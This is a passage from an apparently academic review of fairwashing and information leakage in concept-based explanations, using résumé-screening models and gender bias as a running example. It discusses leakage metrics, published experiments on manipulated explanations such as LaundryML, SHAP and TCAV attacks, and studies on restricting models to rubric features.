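All three studies used images, so we can't infer from their figures how well random concepts would do on résumés. The argument about reconstruction still applies to résumés, because it concerns lists of numbers, whether they came from a picture or a text. Sun and colleagues' text bottleneck starts from embedding similarity, much as Wang and Paschke's image bottleneck does. Text embeddings also contain information about gender, as a later section explains.

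The length of the vocabulary probably matters for text as well. Suppose a text embedding has 768 dimensions, a common size, and varies equally in all of them. Then $K$ random scores capture on average $K/768$ of the variation in any one direction, including a direction for gender. Five scores would capture less than 1%, and 248 scores, the size of Sun and colleagues' Yelp vocabulary, would capture about a third. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than others, so a few scores could reveal more than this. Still, if a five-row table leaks gender, it is more likely that a scorer learned gender than that the five scores happened to reconstruct it.

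Ludan and colleagues' scores of +1, −1 and 0 can carry less hidden information than decimals. But five such scores still allow 243 combinations, and gender as coded here needs only two. An applicant's name could also affect how the language model answers the questions, which the image experiments don't test.

### Measuring leakage

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called LEAK in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* They illustrate the problem with a classifier of celebrity photographs whose score for "young" records whether a basketball team's name is visible, because that helps the classifier recognise men.

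LEAK compares a model's concept scores with the true concept labels. It first sorts the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the outcome $y$, weakest first. It then takes the first $\ell$ concepts and trains two simple linear classifiers to predict $y$, one from the true labels and one from the model's scores. The weakest concepts shouldn't be much help, so if the model's scores do much better than the true labels, they probably contain something extra. The difference is

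$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{CBM}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{GT}}(\ell)$$

where CBM stands for the model's scores, GT for the true labels (the "ground truth"), and $F_1$ is a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. Repeating this for every $\ell$ and averaging gives

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{k \cdot Z}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{GT}}(\ell)$$

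Dividing by $Z$, the average room for improvement over the true labels, makes the maximum LEAK 1. For example, if the true labels of three concepts give $F_1$ values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80 as the concepts are added, and the model's scores give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, then the gaps are 0.20, 0.20 and 0, $Z$ is 0.38, and LEAK is about 0.35.

Makonnen and colleagues use information theory to estimate how much the model's scores reveal about the outcome beyond what the true concepts reveal. They train one classifier on the true concept labels alone and another on those labels and the scores, then compare the probability each assigns to the correct outcomes. If the second classifier assigns more, the scores must contain information about the outcome that the true concepts don't.

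Most tests of the measure used artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. In nearly every setting, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be, so a small estimate from a small sample shouldn't be given much weight.

Both measures concern information about the outcome. A résumé model could get a high LEAK value because its "clear writing" score also reflects spelling, which has nothing to do with gender. To look for leaked gender, an auditor has to compute the measures with gender in place of the outcome.

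### Comparing the provider's scores with independent labels

The auditor needs a sample of résumés from applicants whose gender is known, with the provider's concept scores for each. The check has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict gender from the provider's scores, and measure its accuracy on résumés it hasn't seen.
2. Have people with no connection to the provider label the same résumés for the same concepts, using written definitions, and train a second classifier on their labels.
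3. Compare the two accuracies.

Suppose half the applicants are women, and the annotators label 60% of the men and 40% of the women as "assertive". Guesses of gender based on this label would be right 60% of the time. If guesses based on the provider's score for "assertive" are right 85% of the time, the score contains information about gender that the concept, as people understand it, doesn't seem to account for.

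This fits a definition in Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Inter-concept leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for concept $i$, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the true labels of concepts $i$ and $j$, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The auditor's comparison takes gender as $C_j$, whether or not gender is in the vocabulary.

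If both classifiers get 60%, the likely explanation is that men in this pool do write more assertively. In that case the score is accurately named and has no leakage, but it's still a proxy, and a model that weights it positively will favour men.

A gap can also appear without any leakage. For five honest proxies from the constructed example, each with a correlation of 0.6 with gender, the exact scores identify an applicant's gender 95% of the time. If annotators can only answer yes or no, their labels identify it 92% of the time, because rounding discards real information about the concepts. Annotators should therefore use a scale as fine as the provider's.

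Human error widens the gap too. If an annotator gets one label in five wrong at random, the 60% in the example falls to 56%. Taking the majority of three such annotators brings it back to 58%. If accuracy keeps rising as the auditor adds annotators, noise explains at least part of the gap. Even visible features are hard to label reliably. De Santis and colleagues compared a language model's labels with the human labels in a standard bird dataset and found that they agreed only 74% of the time at best. One non-expert had provided the human label for each feature.

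Equal accuracies can also be falsely reassuring. Annotators who see a woman's name may mark her as less assertive, and their labels would then have the same bias as the provider's scores. Hiding names from annotators helps, though other cues to gender remain in a résumé.

Comparing scores with human labels can also miss leakage when a score measures its concept badly. For example, an "assertive" score might ignore the writing completely and match the applicant's gender 60% of the time. If the human label predicts gender equally well, the comparison shows no gap. Makonnen and colleagues' approach can catch this because it tests whether adding the scores to the human labels improves the prediction of gender. Overall accuracy would stay at 60%, but a measure based on probabilities would show the improvement, because the guess is right 69% of the time when the score and the label agree. The auditor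 should also test all the concepts together, because the "clear writing" and "initiative" scores revealed gender only in combination.

A gap shows that the scores contain information about gender, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The final layer of a bottleneck could ignore that information, and a surrogate's scores aren't an input to the model it explains. In both cases, the auditor has to test the model itself with edited résumés.

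### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept beforehand. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if its scores contain only the information their names describe. In a test on bird species, bottlenecks that limited leakage lost more accuracy than other bottlenecks when concepts were missing.

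Critics usually object that readers can't follow a leaky model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Critics also object that leakage makes a model respond unpredictably when someone corrects a concept score. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to perform well when people supply the correct values for all its concepts, and calls leakage "benign" if the model stays accurate and responds properly to corrections. Debole and colleagues, who designed a measure to detect leakage, also doubt that it should be avoided at all costs.

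This is a good argument against demanding zero leakage from a résumé model. A "clear writing" score that also reflects how carefully someone tailored an application could improve predictions without harming anyone. But a model can be accurate and respond properly to corrections while its scores leak gender. If past hiring decisions favoured men, a vocabulary without gender is incomplete for predicting those decisions, and scores that leak gender will make the model more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that fairness concerns are legitimate, but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. An auditor can't set them aside, and so needs to know what the scores leak as well as how much.

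## What do experiments on manipulated explanations show, and how close do they come to this case?

Constructed examples can show how a vocabulary might hide a model's reliance on gender, but not whether one would do so on real data. Since 2019, researchers have run experiments in which a provider manipulates an explanation to make a model look fairer or sounder than it is. The provider changes the surrogate, the model, the people used for comparison, the examples that define a concept, or the units of the explanation. Changing the units comes closest to choosing a concept vocabulary.

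### Changing the surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search for fairer-looking lists of if-then rules with a program called LaundryML. One of their models used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it predicted to have a high income differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the model on 91% of people and had a gap of 6 points.

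They then ran an auditing tool that ranks the input columns by their influence on the output. Gender ranked second for the model and last for the rule list, so an auditor who assumed the rule list was a faithful copy of the model would conclude that gender hardly mattered. The method worked less well on criminal records, where race fell from fifth to thirteenth but the rule list agreed with the model on only 75% of people.

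LaundryML can also generate a separate explanation for each person who complains. The census model gave an unfavourable prediction to 2,634 women in parts of the data where it treated men and women noticeably differently. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that matched her result and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

The rule lists agreed with the model slightly less often on people the provider hadn't used to build them, so an auditor might catch a provider by testing the explanation on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this idea on four datasets and four types of model. Some of their surrogates were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums much like the résumé table. These were less than half as unfair as the model, yet their fidelity was above 81% on criminal records and at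 least 90% on the other three datasets. Their fidelity was about as high on new people. Some also fitted models they weren't built for. One surrogate had a fidelity of 95% to a neural network and between 93% and 95% to three other types of model. Low or falling fidelity is therefore an unreliable sign of fairwashing.

A rule list that never mentions gender is similar to a concept table without a gender row, but LaundryML searches for surrogates with more equal outcomes. The constructed surrogate with twenty proxies reproduced nearly the whole gap between men and women, so by LaundryML's standard it hides almost nothing, even though it attributes that gap to innocuous concepts. These experiments are good evidence that an accurate-looking explanation can understate unequal outcomes, but weaker evidence that it can hide direct reliance on a protected attribute.

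An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), *"How do I fool you?"*, may come closer to this case. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani examined whether surrogates could explain a model with high fidelity using innocuous-looking features very different from the model's own. This is nearly the same as choosing a vocabulary, except that the features are ready-made instead of concepts scored from a text.

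### Changing the model or the comparison group

Other experiments target LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain one decision at a time by giving each feature a weight. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) changed the model. They built a classifier that could be unfair on real inputs but appear fair on other data, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025). LIME and SHAP run a model on artificially altered inputs, so their explanations mostly reflected the fair behaviour.

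SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the model's output:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output for a person when only the features in $S$ are known. The weight of feature $i$ is how much the expected output changes when $i$ is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the person's features one at a time. The weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

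If the model is a weighted sum of unrelated features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the comparison group's average. A feature therefore matters in the explanation only if the person differs from that average. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) exploited this by choosing a comparison group that made a protected feature look less important while still resembling the original data.

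### Changing the units of the explanation

Hwang and colleagues changed how the explanation describes people but kept the comparison group the same. In their illustration, a lender refuses a loan to Ann, who is 30. Her age gets a large weight in the explanation because 30 is low for this lender's applicants. The lender then replaces exact ages with "below 50" and "50 and above". Ann is now in the same bracket as most applicants, so her age gets less weight, although the model and its decision do not change.

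Suppose, for illustration, that each year of age adds 0.05 to a credit score and the average applicant is 45. Ann's age contributes $0.05 \times (30 - 45) = -0.75$. If the lender represents everyone below 50 by a typical age of 38, and the overall average stays at 45, her age contributes $0.05 \times (38 - 45) = -0.35$. The explanation now accounts for 0.40 less of the gap between Ann and the average applicant, but it still implies a refusal unless her score was close to the threshold.

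Hwang and colleagues found the same effect for a real person in Virginia census data, using a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. With exact ages, age had a weight of 0.99 and was the most important feature. When they grouped ages into 12 equal-width brackets of roughly six years and represented each bracket by its median age, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. This example covers only one person, so it can't show how often such drops happen.

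Their larger experiments fall into two sets, which support different claims. In one set, they trained a new model each time they changed the age brackets. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. But a model that knows only that someone is below 50 can't treat a 30-year-old differently from a 45-year-old. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the new model had less information about age and actually relied on it less.

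They also retrained models with simpler race categories, such as "Asian" and "everyone else". With this split, race was the most important feature for far fewer people, but its average weight for those people was higher than before. A lower overall average can therefore hide stronger effects on a small group.

In the other set of experiments, they trained the model on the original data, kept it fixed, and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. This is the closest published analogue to curating a concept vocabulary, because the same model gets a different explanation. They searched for age brackets that pushed age down the ranking without making the explanation less faithful than equal-width brackets would. These brackets usually hid age better than equal-width ones, but with more brackets, age stayed closer to its rank with exact ages. Fidelity on the income data ranged from 89% with two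 brackets to about 95% with seven. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, it ranged from 94% to 97%.

Merging racial categories worked even better. When Hwang and colleagues put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, race became much less important on both datasets. On the insurance data, its importance fell close to zero, with a fidelity of 98%. They suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that merging weakens it.

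Fidelity here means the share of people for whom the weights add up to the model's original decision. The insurance data covers 25,524 people, so at 98% fidelity the weights add up to a different decision for about 510 of them. The 98% fidelity also suggests that blurring race in this way rarely reverses a decision. The merged categories may therefore have hidden an effect that was small for most people, or large for a few.

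The paper is inconsistent about whether the model stays fixed. In its account of the experimental setup, the attack uses a model trained on the original data and changes only the explainer's inputs, but in the formal description of the same attack, the model is always trained on the transformed feature. The first account is probably right, because it is more explicit and appears more than once. If the second were right, the fall in importance could be partly due to the model having lost information about race. Hwang and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check it before relying on the result.

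In Hwang and colleagues' scenario, the auditor receives the processed data and can run the model and SHAP on it, but does not control how the provider prepared it. Nothing in the data looks suspicious, because analysts routinely bracket ages and merge small racial categories. Hwang and colleagues point out that an auditor could prohibit a biased comparison group as an obvious manipulation, but that an analyst could legitimately take these steps. They recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

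Merging concepts on a résumé could have the same effect. In the constructed model $s = E + A$, which adds experience and gender, suppose 30% of women and no men mention a women's organisation. If the vocabulary contains only experience and "women's organisation", the surrogate gives the second concept a weight of −1.18, which should alarm any auditor. But if 30% of men mention some other club, and the company merges the two concepts into "member of an organisation", men and women are equally likely to have the merged concept, so its weight is 0.

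In this tiny vocabulary, $R^2$ falls from 0.59 to 0.50, which might make an auditor ask what changed. But if the vocabulary also contains the twenty proxies from earlier, $R^2$ is 0.96 even without the revealing concept, so restoring it could add at most 0.04.

The analogy has limits. Race and age were columns in Hwang and colleagues' data and stayed in the explanation under their own names with smaller weights, whereas a curated concept vocabulary can leave gender out altogether. Text also has no gender column to bracket or merge, so someone first has to decide which words signal gender.

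### Changing the examples that define a concept

A provider can also keep a concept's name but change what it measures. In TCAV, changing the concept's examples can do this, because they determine its direction inside the model. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) altered the examples without changing the image classifier. It changed each colour value in the pictures by at most about 3% of its range, which was enough to shift the examples' positions in the model's internal representation.

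With the altered pictures, "scaly" looked much less important for recognising snakes, although the size of the effect varied by species and layer. Altering pictures could also make an irrelevant concept look important. After pictures of corgis were altered so that the model's internal representation of them resembled that of honeycomb patterns, "corgi" appeared to be important for recognising honeycombs. Some of the alterations also worked on other models. Pictures of stripes altered for one network made "striped" look irrelevant to zebras in two networks of different designs.

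An auditor would see a correct label, pictures that look almost normal and an unmodified model. This exact trick doesn't transfer to text, because a provider can't change a word in a résumé by 3%. But the provider could choose which résumés to use as examples, and it also chooses the inputs that serve as the contrast.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked the contrast. One of the methods they analyse simply subtracts one average from another:

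$$v = \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{x \in C} f_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{x \in R} f_l(x)$$

Here $C$ contains the $n_C$ examples of the concept, $R$ contains the $n_R$ contrasting examples, and $f_l(x)$ stands for the model's activations at layer $l$. Anything that both sets share cancels out.

Suppose the activations store gender as a single number, +1 for men and −1 for women. The company collects examples of "women's organisation", and 95% of them come from women, so their average gender value is −0.90. If half the contrasting résumés come from women, the average for those résumés is 0, and the concept's direction has a gender component of −0.90. If 95% of the contrasting résumés come from women too, the component is 0. With this second set, a model that relies on gender and ignores membership of organisations would show no sensitivity to "women's organisation". The company could put the concept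 on its list and cite the result as evidence of fairness.

An honest analyst might choose the same contrast, because matching the two sets by gender is a sensible way to test whether membership itself matters. The result is misleading when someone presents it as an answer about gender.

Schnoor and colleagues also attacked an image classifier. By changing the concept's direction, they pushed the sensitivities of several classes towards positive or negative values of their choice. They worked directly on the model's internal numbers and describe the attack as a worst case. It remains unclear how much a provider could shift sensitivities by choosing real contrasting examples, particularly for text.

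### Different explanations without any manipulation

Two further image studies show how much concept-based explanations can vary when nobody is trying to deceive. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier by fitting a concept surrogate with each of two probe datasets. Probe datasets are collections of labelled images that connect a model's behaviour to concepts. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

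The same thing happened with other methods. Of 123 network units, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. One unit was named "pool table" using one dataset and "horse" using the other. For TCAV, the two directions found for the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in its table), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images is responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12% of one dataset and 0.5% of the other.

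Their results matter for vocabularies because researchers usually choose a probe dataset for the concept labels it already has. A company might explain its model with a public collection of résumés that annotators had labelled for skills and qualifications. The explanation would leave out gender because the labels did, even though no one at the company had decided to hide it. A company that did want to hide gender could pick the same collection on purpose and say it chose it for the existing labels.

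Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, varied the model while keeping the data and concept list the same. They trained ten concept bottleneck models together and rewarded them for scoring the concepts differently. Each stayed within a small margin of a reference model's performance. On animal photographs, the models' lists of their ten most important concepts contained 59 different concepts in total, compared with 10 if they had all relied on the same ones. One model recognised beavers partly by their teeth and small size, while another relied mostly on features beavers lack, such as stripes.

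The models also differed in fairness. Feng and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to measure how much more often a model correctly recognised a feature in one group of people than in another. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 among models of similar accuracy. They present this as good news, because a developer can choose the fairest model without losing accuracy. But they also warn of "post hoc cherry-picking", and suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the models alongside the chosen one.

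With ten such models, the résumé company could deploy the one whose top five concepts look most respectable. This differs from choosing a surrogate, because the company would use the model it describes. That may make the choice acceptable, but it depends partly on whether the concept scores leak information beyond the concepts they name.

### Are explanations too flexible to trust?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this kind of flexibility makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for holding providers to account. They distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, whereas a bank that has to explain a refusal to a customer who might sue would prefer one the customer can't contest.

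Bordt and colleagues start from the point that someone who wants to challenge a decision, or do better next time, needs a true explanation. But they argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert who can inspect all of it. Each explanation method answers a slightly different question. LIME measures how the output changes close to the person's data, while SHAP compares the person with a reference group. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would reverse the decision.

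Researchers applied four explanation methods to the same decision by the same model. In one explanation the first of 12 features contributed strongly, while in another the ninth mattered most. A provider can therefore influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings or the reference group, or through the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. It doesn't have to falsify anything, and a critic can't point to a correct explanation that it should have given.

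Bordt and colleagues also note that an explanation's vocabulary is limited to what the data describe. If smoking causes a disease but the data record only age and blood pressure, the explanation may attribute the disease to age. They add that this limit applies even when the parties cooperate. In an adversarial context, the provider of a concept-based explanation can also choose the concepts available to the explanation.

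Auditors can check some explanations, which is a good reply to part of this argument. Once someone has specified an edit, there is a right answer about how the model responds to it, even though there may be none about how to divide credit for a decision among features, where methods disagree. Suppose an auditor swaps the names and pronouns on 1,000 résumés and the average score changes by 0.05. An explanation that predicts no change is wrong about those edits, even if it and many others fit the original résumés equally well. Gao and Chen did this kind of check when they compared predicted and measured effects on restaurant reviews.

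Bordt and colleagues anticipate something like this reply. They say an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases the explanation is redundant, so it's better to test the decisions directly. For reliance on gender, this seems mostly right. An auditor could find the change of 0.05 by using the edited résumés, even if the company had never supplied a table. The table is still useful in one way, because it commits the company to predictions that an auditor can refute.

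The reply also depends on access to the model. A rejected applicant usually has one decision and one explanation, and can't run the model on edited résumés. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for applicants than for auditors who can query the model with their own inputs. Their technical discussion covers explanations of single decisions based on tabular data. Applying it to concept vocabularies for text is an extrapolation, but a natural one, because a vocabulary gives the provider one more thing to choose.

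### The missing experiment

The main experiments can be compared by what they varied, what kind of data they used, and whether they measured anything about a protected group.

| Study | What varied | Data | Explained with concepts? | Protected group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aïvodji and colleagues (2019 and 2021) | The surrogate | Tables | No | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues | The units | Tables | No | Yes |
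| Brown and Kvinge | Examples of the concept | Images | Yes | No |
| Schnoor and colleagues | The concept's direction | Images | Yes | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | The probe dataset | Images | Yes | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The model | Images | Yes | Yes, as a gap in accuracy |

None of these experiments used text or curated a list of concepts to hide a protected attribute, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does both. The case for concern therefore rests on the algebra of omitted variables and on experiments with tabular and image data. Together they show that the manipulation is plausible, but not how well it would work on a real text model or how many people it would fool.

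A direct test would need text models whose reliance on gender is known. Researchers could train several models on résumés with hiring scores adjusted to give men no bonus, a small one or a large one. Another model could learn from scores that reward unbroken careers, so that it would depend on a proxy for gender. Training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, so the researchers would measure each model's reliance by editing names, pronouns and other signals of gender.

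They would then explain every model with several vocabularies of the same length. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' user study, most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, so that is a reasonable maximum. The vocabularies would be:

- **Standard:** the output of an existing pipeline, repeated perhaps twenty times because the lists vary by chance.
- **Gender removed:** the same lists with every gendered concept replaced by the pipeline's next candidate.
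- **Random replacement:** the same lists with an equal number of other concepts replaced, to show how much any change to the list matters.
- **Merged:** the same lists with gendered concepts combined into broader ones, and the gaps filled from the pipeline.
- **Gender included:** the same lists with an explicit concept for gender in place of one other entry.

The models would stay fixed, so any difference between explanations of the same model would come from the vocabulary. For each explanation, the researchers would record its fidelity separately for men and women, and compare its predicted effect of changing gender with the measured effect. They would also show the tables to people with auditing experience, without revealing how they chose the concepts, and ask whether each model relies on gender.

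If auditors who saw the gender-removed tables cleared the biased models as often as the unbiased ones, and fidelity hardly fell, curation would have hidden the bias. A clear fall in fidelity would mean that real résumés contain fewer usable proxies than the constructed example assumes, and that checking fidelity offers more protection than it appears to. The results for the standard vocabularies might be the most informative. If ordinary pipelines leave gender out in most runs, a provider could hide its model's reliance on gender without curating anything, and an auditor could infer very little about the provider's intentions from a missing gender row.

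## Is it fairwashing if the model itself is restricted to the vocabulary?

Suppose two companies publish the same five-row table, with no row for gender. The first company's table is a surrogate for an unrestricted language model, so gender could affect every decision without appearing in the table. The second company's model is a concept bottleneck, so gender can affect a decision only by changing one of the five scores.

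Restricting a model in this way isn't fairwashing in itself, because the table can give a true impression. It becomes fairwashing if the company knows that gender affects the scores and says nothing, or if it presents the table as proof that men and women get equal outcomes. For text, the best evidence on how much a restriction achieves comes from Isley and colleagues, who wanted to reduce bias rather than hide it.

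### Training on deliberately biased scores

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each containing a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then deliberately biased them. For each applicant, they drew a random number with an average of $b$ and added it to the score for men or subtracted it for women. They varied $b$ from 0 to 2.5. At $b = 2.5$, men gained an average of 5 points relative to women, a large shift given that most applicants score between 10 and 17.

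They then trained models to predict the biased scores. The first model used text embeddings, about 1,000 numbers per applicant, plus some structured data with no gender field. Leaving out that field made almost no difference, because a linear model could predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher probability of being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman, so 50% is no better than guessing.

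Isley and colleagues define the bias of a model $h$ by editing the applications:

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))\big]$$

Here $T(X,m)$ and $T(X,f)$ are versions of application $X$ that present the applicant as a man and as a woman. This is reliance in the counterfactual sense, averaged over all applicants. A language model changed pronouns, titles, family terms and single-sex organisations, and each name was replaced with that of a past applicant from the same country. The edit did not change subjects or hobbies, such as nursing and ballet.

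For a linear model, the definition reduces to a simple product:

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = s^\top \alpha, \qquad s = \mathbb{E}\big[r(T(X,m)) - r(T(X,f))\big]$$

where $r$ turns an application into a list of features and $\alpha$ holds the model's weights. To get the bias, multiply each feature's average shift under the edit by its weight, and add up the results. A feature contributes only if the edit changes it and the model uses it. Biased training scores can distort the weights, but they can't change the shifts. If none of the features responds to the edit, the bias is therefore zero however unfair the training scores were.

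The embeddings did respond to the edit, and strongly. Isley and colleagues prove that when the injected bias depends only on gender, a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its features allow has a bias of

$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \text{baseline} + 2b \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(T(X,m)) - \pi(T(X,f))\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that an applicant is a man, given the features. They estimated the expectation at 0.912. The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores, which was the 0.67 points against men described earlier. The formula therefore gives about $-0.67 + 1.82b$, and the measured bias matched it almost perfectly. At $b = 2.5$, presenting the same applicant as a man is worth about 3.9 points.

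The formula also shows how an audit can mislead. At $b \approx 0.37$ the two terms cancel, so edited applications would show no average bias, even though the training scores favoured men by about 0.7 points.

### What the rubric changed

Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant. Of these, 335 described academic records, 39 letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 work history. Language models scored every application on the rubric, which had no entry for gender. A separate model used embeddings of redacted applications, with names and gendered words replaced by neutral ones. Isley and colleagues compared the top 20% of applicants under each model.

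| | Text embeddings | Redacted embeddings | Rubric features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for predicting gender | 99.6% | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Bias under the gender edit | Rises steeply with $b$ | Negligible by design | Virtually zero at every $b$ |
| Women in the top 20% | Almost none at $b = 2.5$ | Fewer than with the rubric | Stable as $b$ rises |
| Original scores of the top 20% | Fall as $b$ rises | Lower than with the rubric | Highest at every $b$ |

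Average grades and admissions-test results showed the same pattern as the original scores.

The redacted embeddings show why zero bias under a gender edit isn't enough. The edit can't affect a model that never sees names or pronouns, but the rest of the text still predicts gender with an AUC of 81.2%. A model trained on biased scores can learn to penalize whatever distinguishes women's applications. Rubric features could in principle allow this too. The stable share of women suggests that any such effect was small, but an AUC for the rubric would have been more direct evidence.

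The near-zero bias is also partly due to the edit. Isley and colleagues didn't edit transcripts, which contained no names or explicit references to gender. Most of the rubric describes academic records, so the edit could probably shift only some of the other 61 features. The comparison of cohorts also favours the rubric a little, because staff from the programme helped to write it and the programme's own scores counted as the truth.

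Models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the restricted rubric model did, but the rubric model was best at predicting the original, unbiased scores. A company usually can't see unbiased scores. If it tests both kinds of model against its past hiring decisions, the restricted one will look worse because it has learned less of the bias, which could discourage a provider from restricting its model.

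Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a similar pattern when training language models to recommend either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. A reward model scored candidate answers so that the language model could learn from the best ones. When they made the preference labels favour gender stereotypes, standard reward models passed the bias on, but those built from named criteria passed on little of it. One criterion recorded whether an answer treated people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn the stereotype from other criteria that correlate with it.

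### How a restriction can create bias

Isley and colleagues also warn that leaving relevant concepts out of a model can create bias even when the training scores are fair. A constructed example with two concepts shows how.

Suppose that in the résumé company's past scores, applicants with programming experience got 2 points and all others got 0. Half the applicants are women, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women have programming experience. Half the women and none of the men mention a women's organisation. Women who mention one are as likely to have programming experience as women who don't.

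If the vocabulary contains both concepts, a regression gives programming a weight of 2 and "women's organisation" a weight of 0. Changing an applicant's gender then does not affect the score.

Now the company drops programming from the vocabulary. Of the applicants who mention a women's organisation, 20% have programming experience, which is worth an average of 0.4 points. Two-thirds of the remaining applicants are men, and 47% of this group have programming experience, worth an average of 0.93 points. "Women's organisation" therefore gets a weight of −0.53. If the gender edit gives half the female versions a women's organisation and the male versions none, the bias is

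$$s\alpha = (0 - 0.5) \times (-0.53) \approx 0.27$$

The model now favours men by 0.27 points on average, although the scores it learned from included no penalty for being a woman. Because this regression makes the decisions, women actually lose points.

Putting "programming" back solves the problem. Deleting "women's organisation" as well would bring the measured bias to zero, but any remaining concept more common among men, such as "team sport", would pick up some of the weight of "programming". A gender edit that doesn't change sports wouldn't detect this.

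Isley and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened at Amazon, where an internal hiring algorithm penalised résumés containing terms like "women's". A model that lacked job-relevant features correlated with gender could have learned this penalty even from fair hiring decisions, though most people blame biased decisions in the training data. A company that restricts its model to five respectable concepts runs a greater risk of this than one that uses 396.

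### A bottleneck that barely reduced bias

A restriction achieved much less in an image study by Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They trained models to recognise 200 activities, such as frying, in 20,792 photographs of people. Men and women appeared about equally often overall, but one gender made up about 62% of the pictures of each activity on average. A language model proposed the concepts, mostly objects and places, and initial filtering left 1,976 of them. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, scored each picture on these concepts, and a linear layer predicted the activity from the scores.

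Tong and colleagues discuss leakage from concept scores, but their two leakage measures concern what an activity label reveals about gender. Dataset leakage is how accurately someone could guess a person's gender from the correct label alone, and model leakage is how accurately they could guess it from the model's predicted label. Since a model's mistakes affect how much its predictions reveal, Tong and colleagues randomly corrupt the correct labels until they are only as accurate as the model. Bias amplification is the model leakage minus the leakage from these corrupted labels. For example, if guesses of gender are right 57% of the time from the corrupted labels and 65% of the time from the model's predictions, the model amplifies bias by 8 percentage points.

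| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Unrestricted network, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept bottleneck, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Bottleneck with top scores only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Bottleneck with top scores only, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

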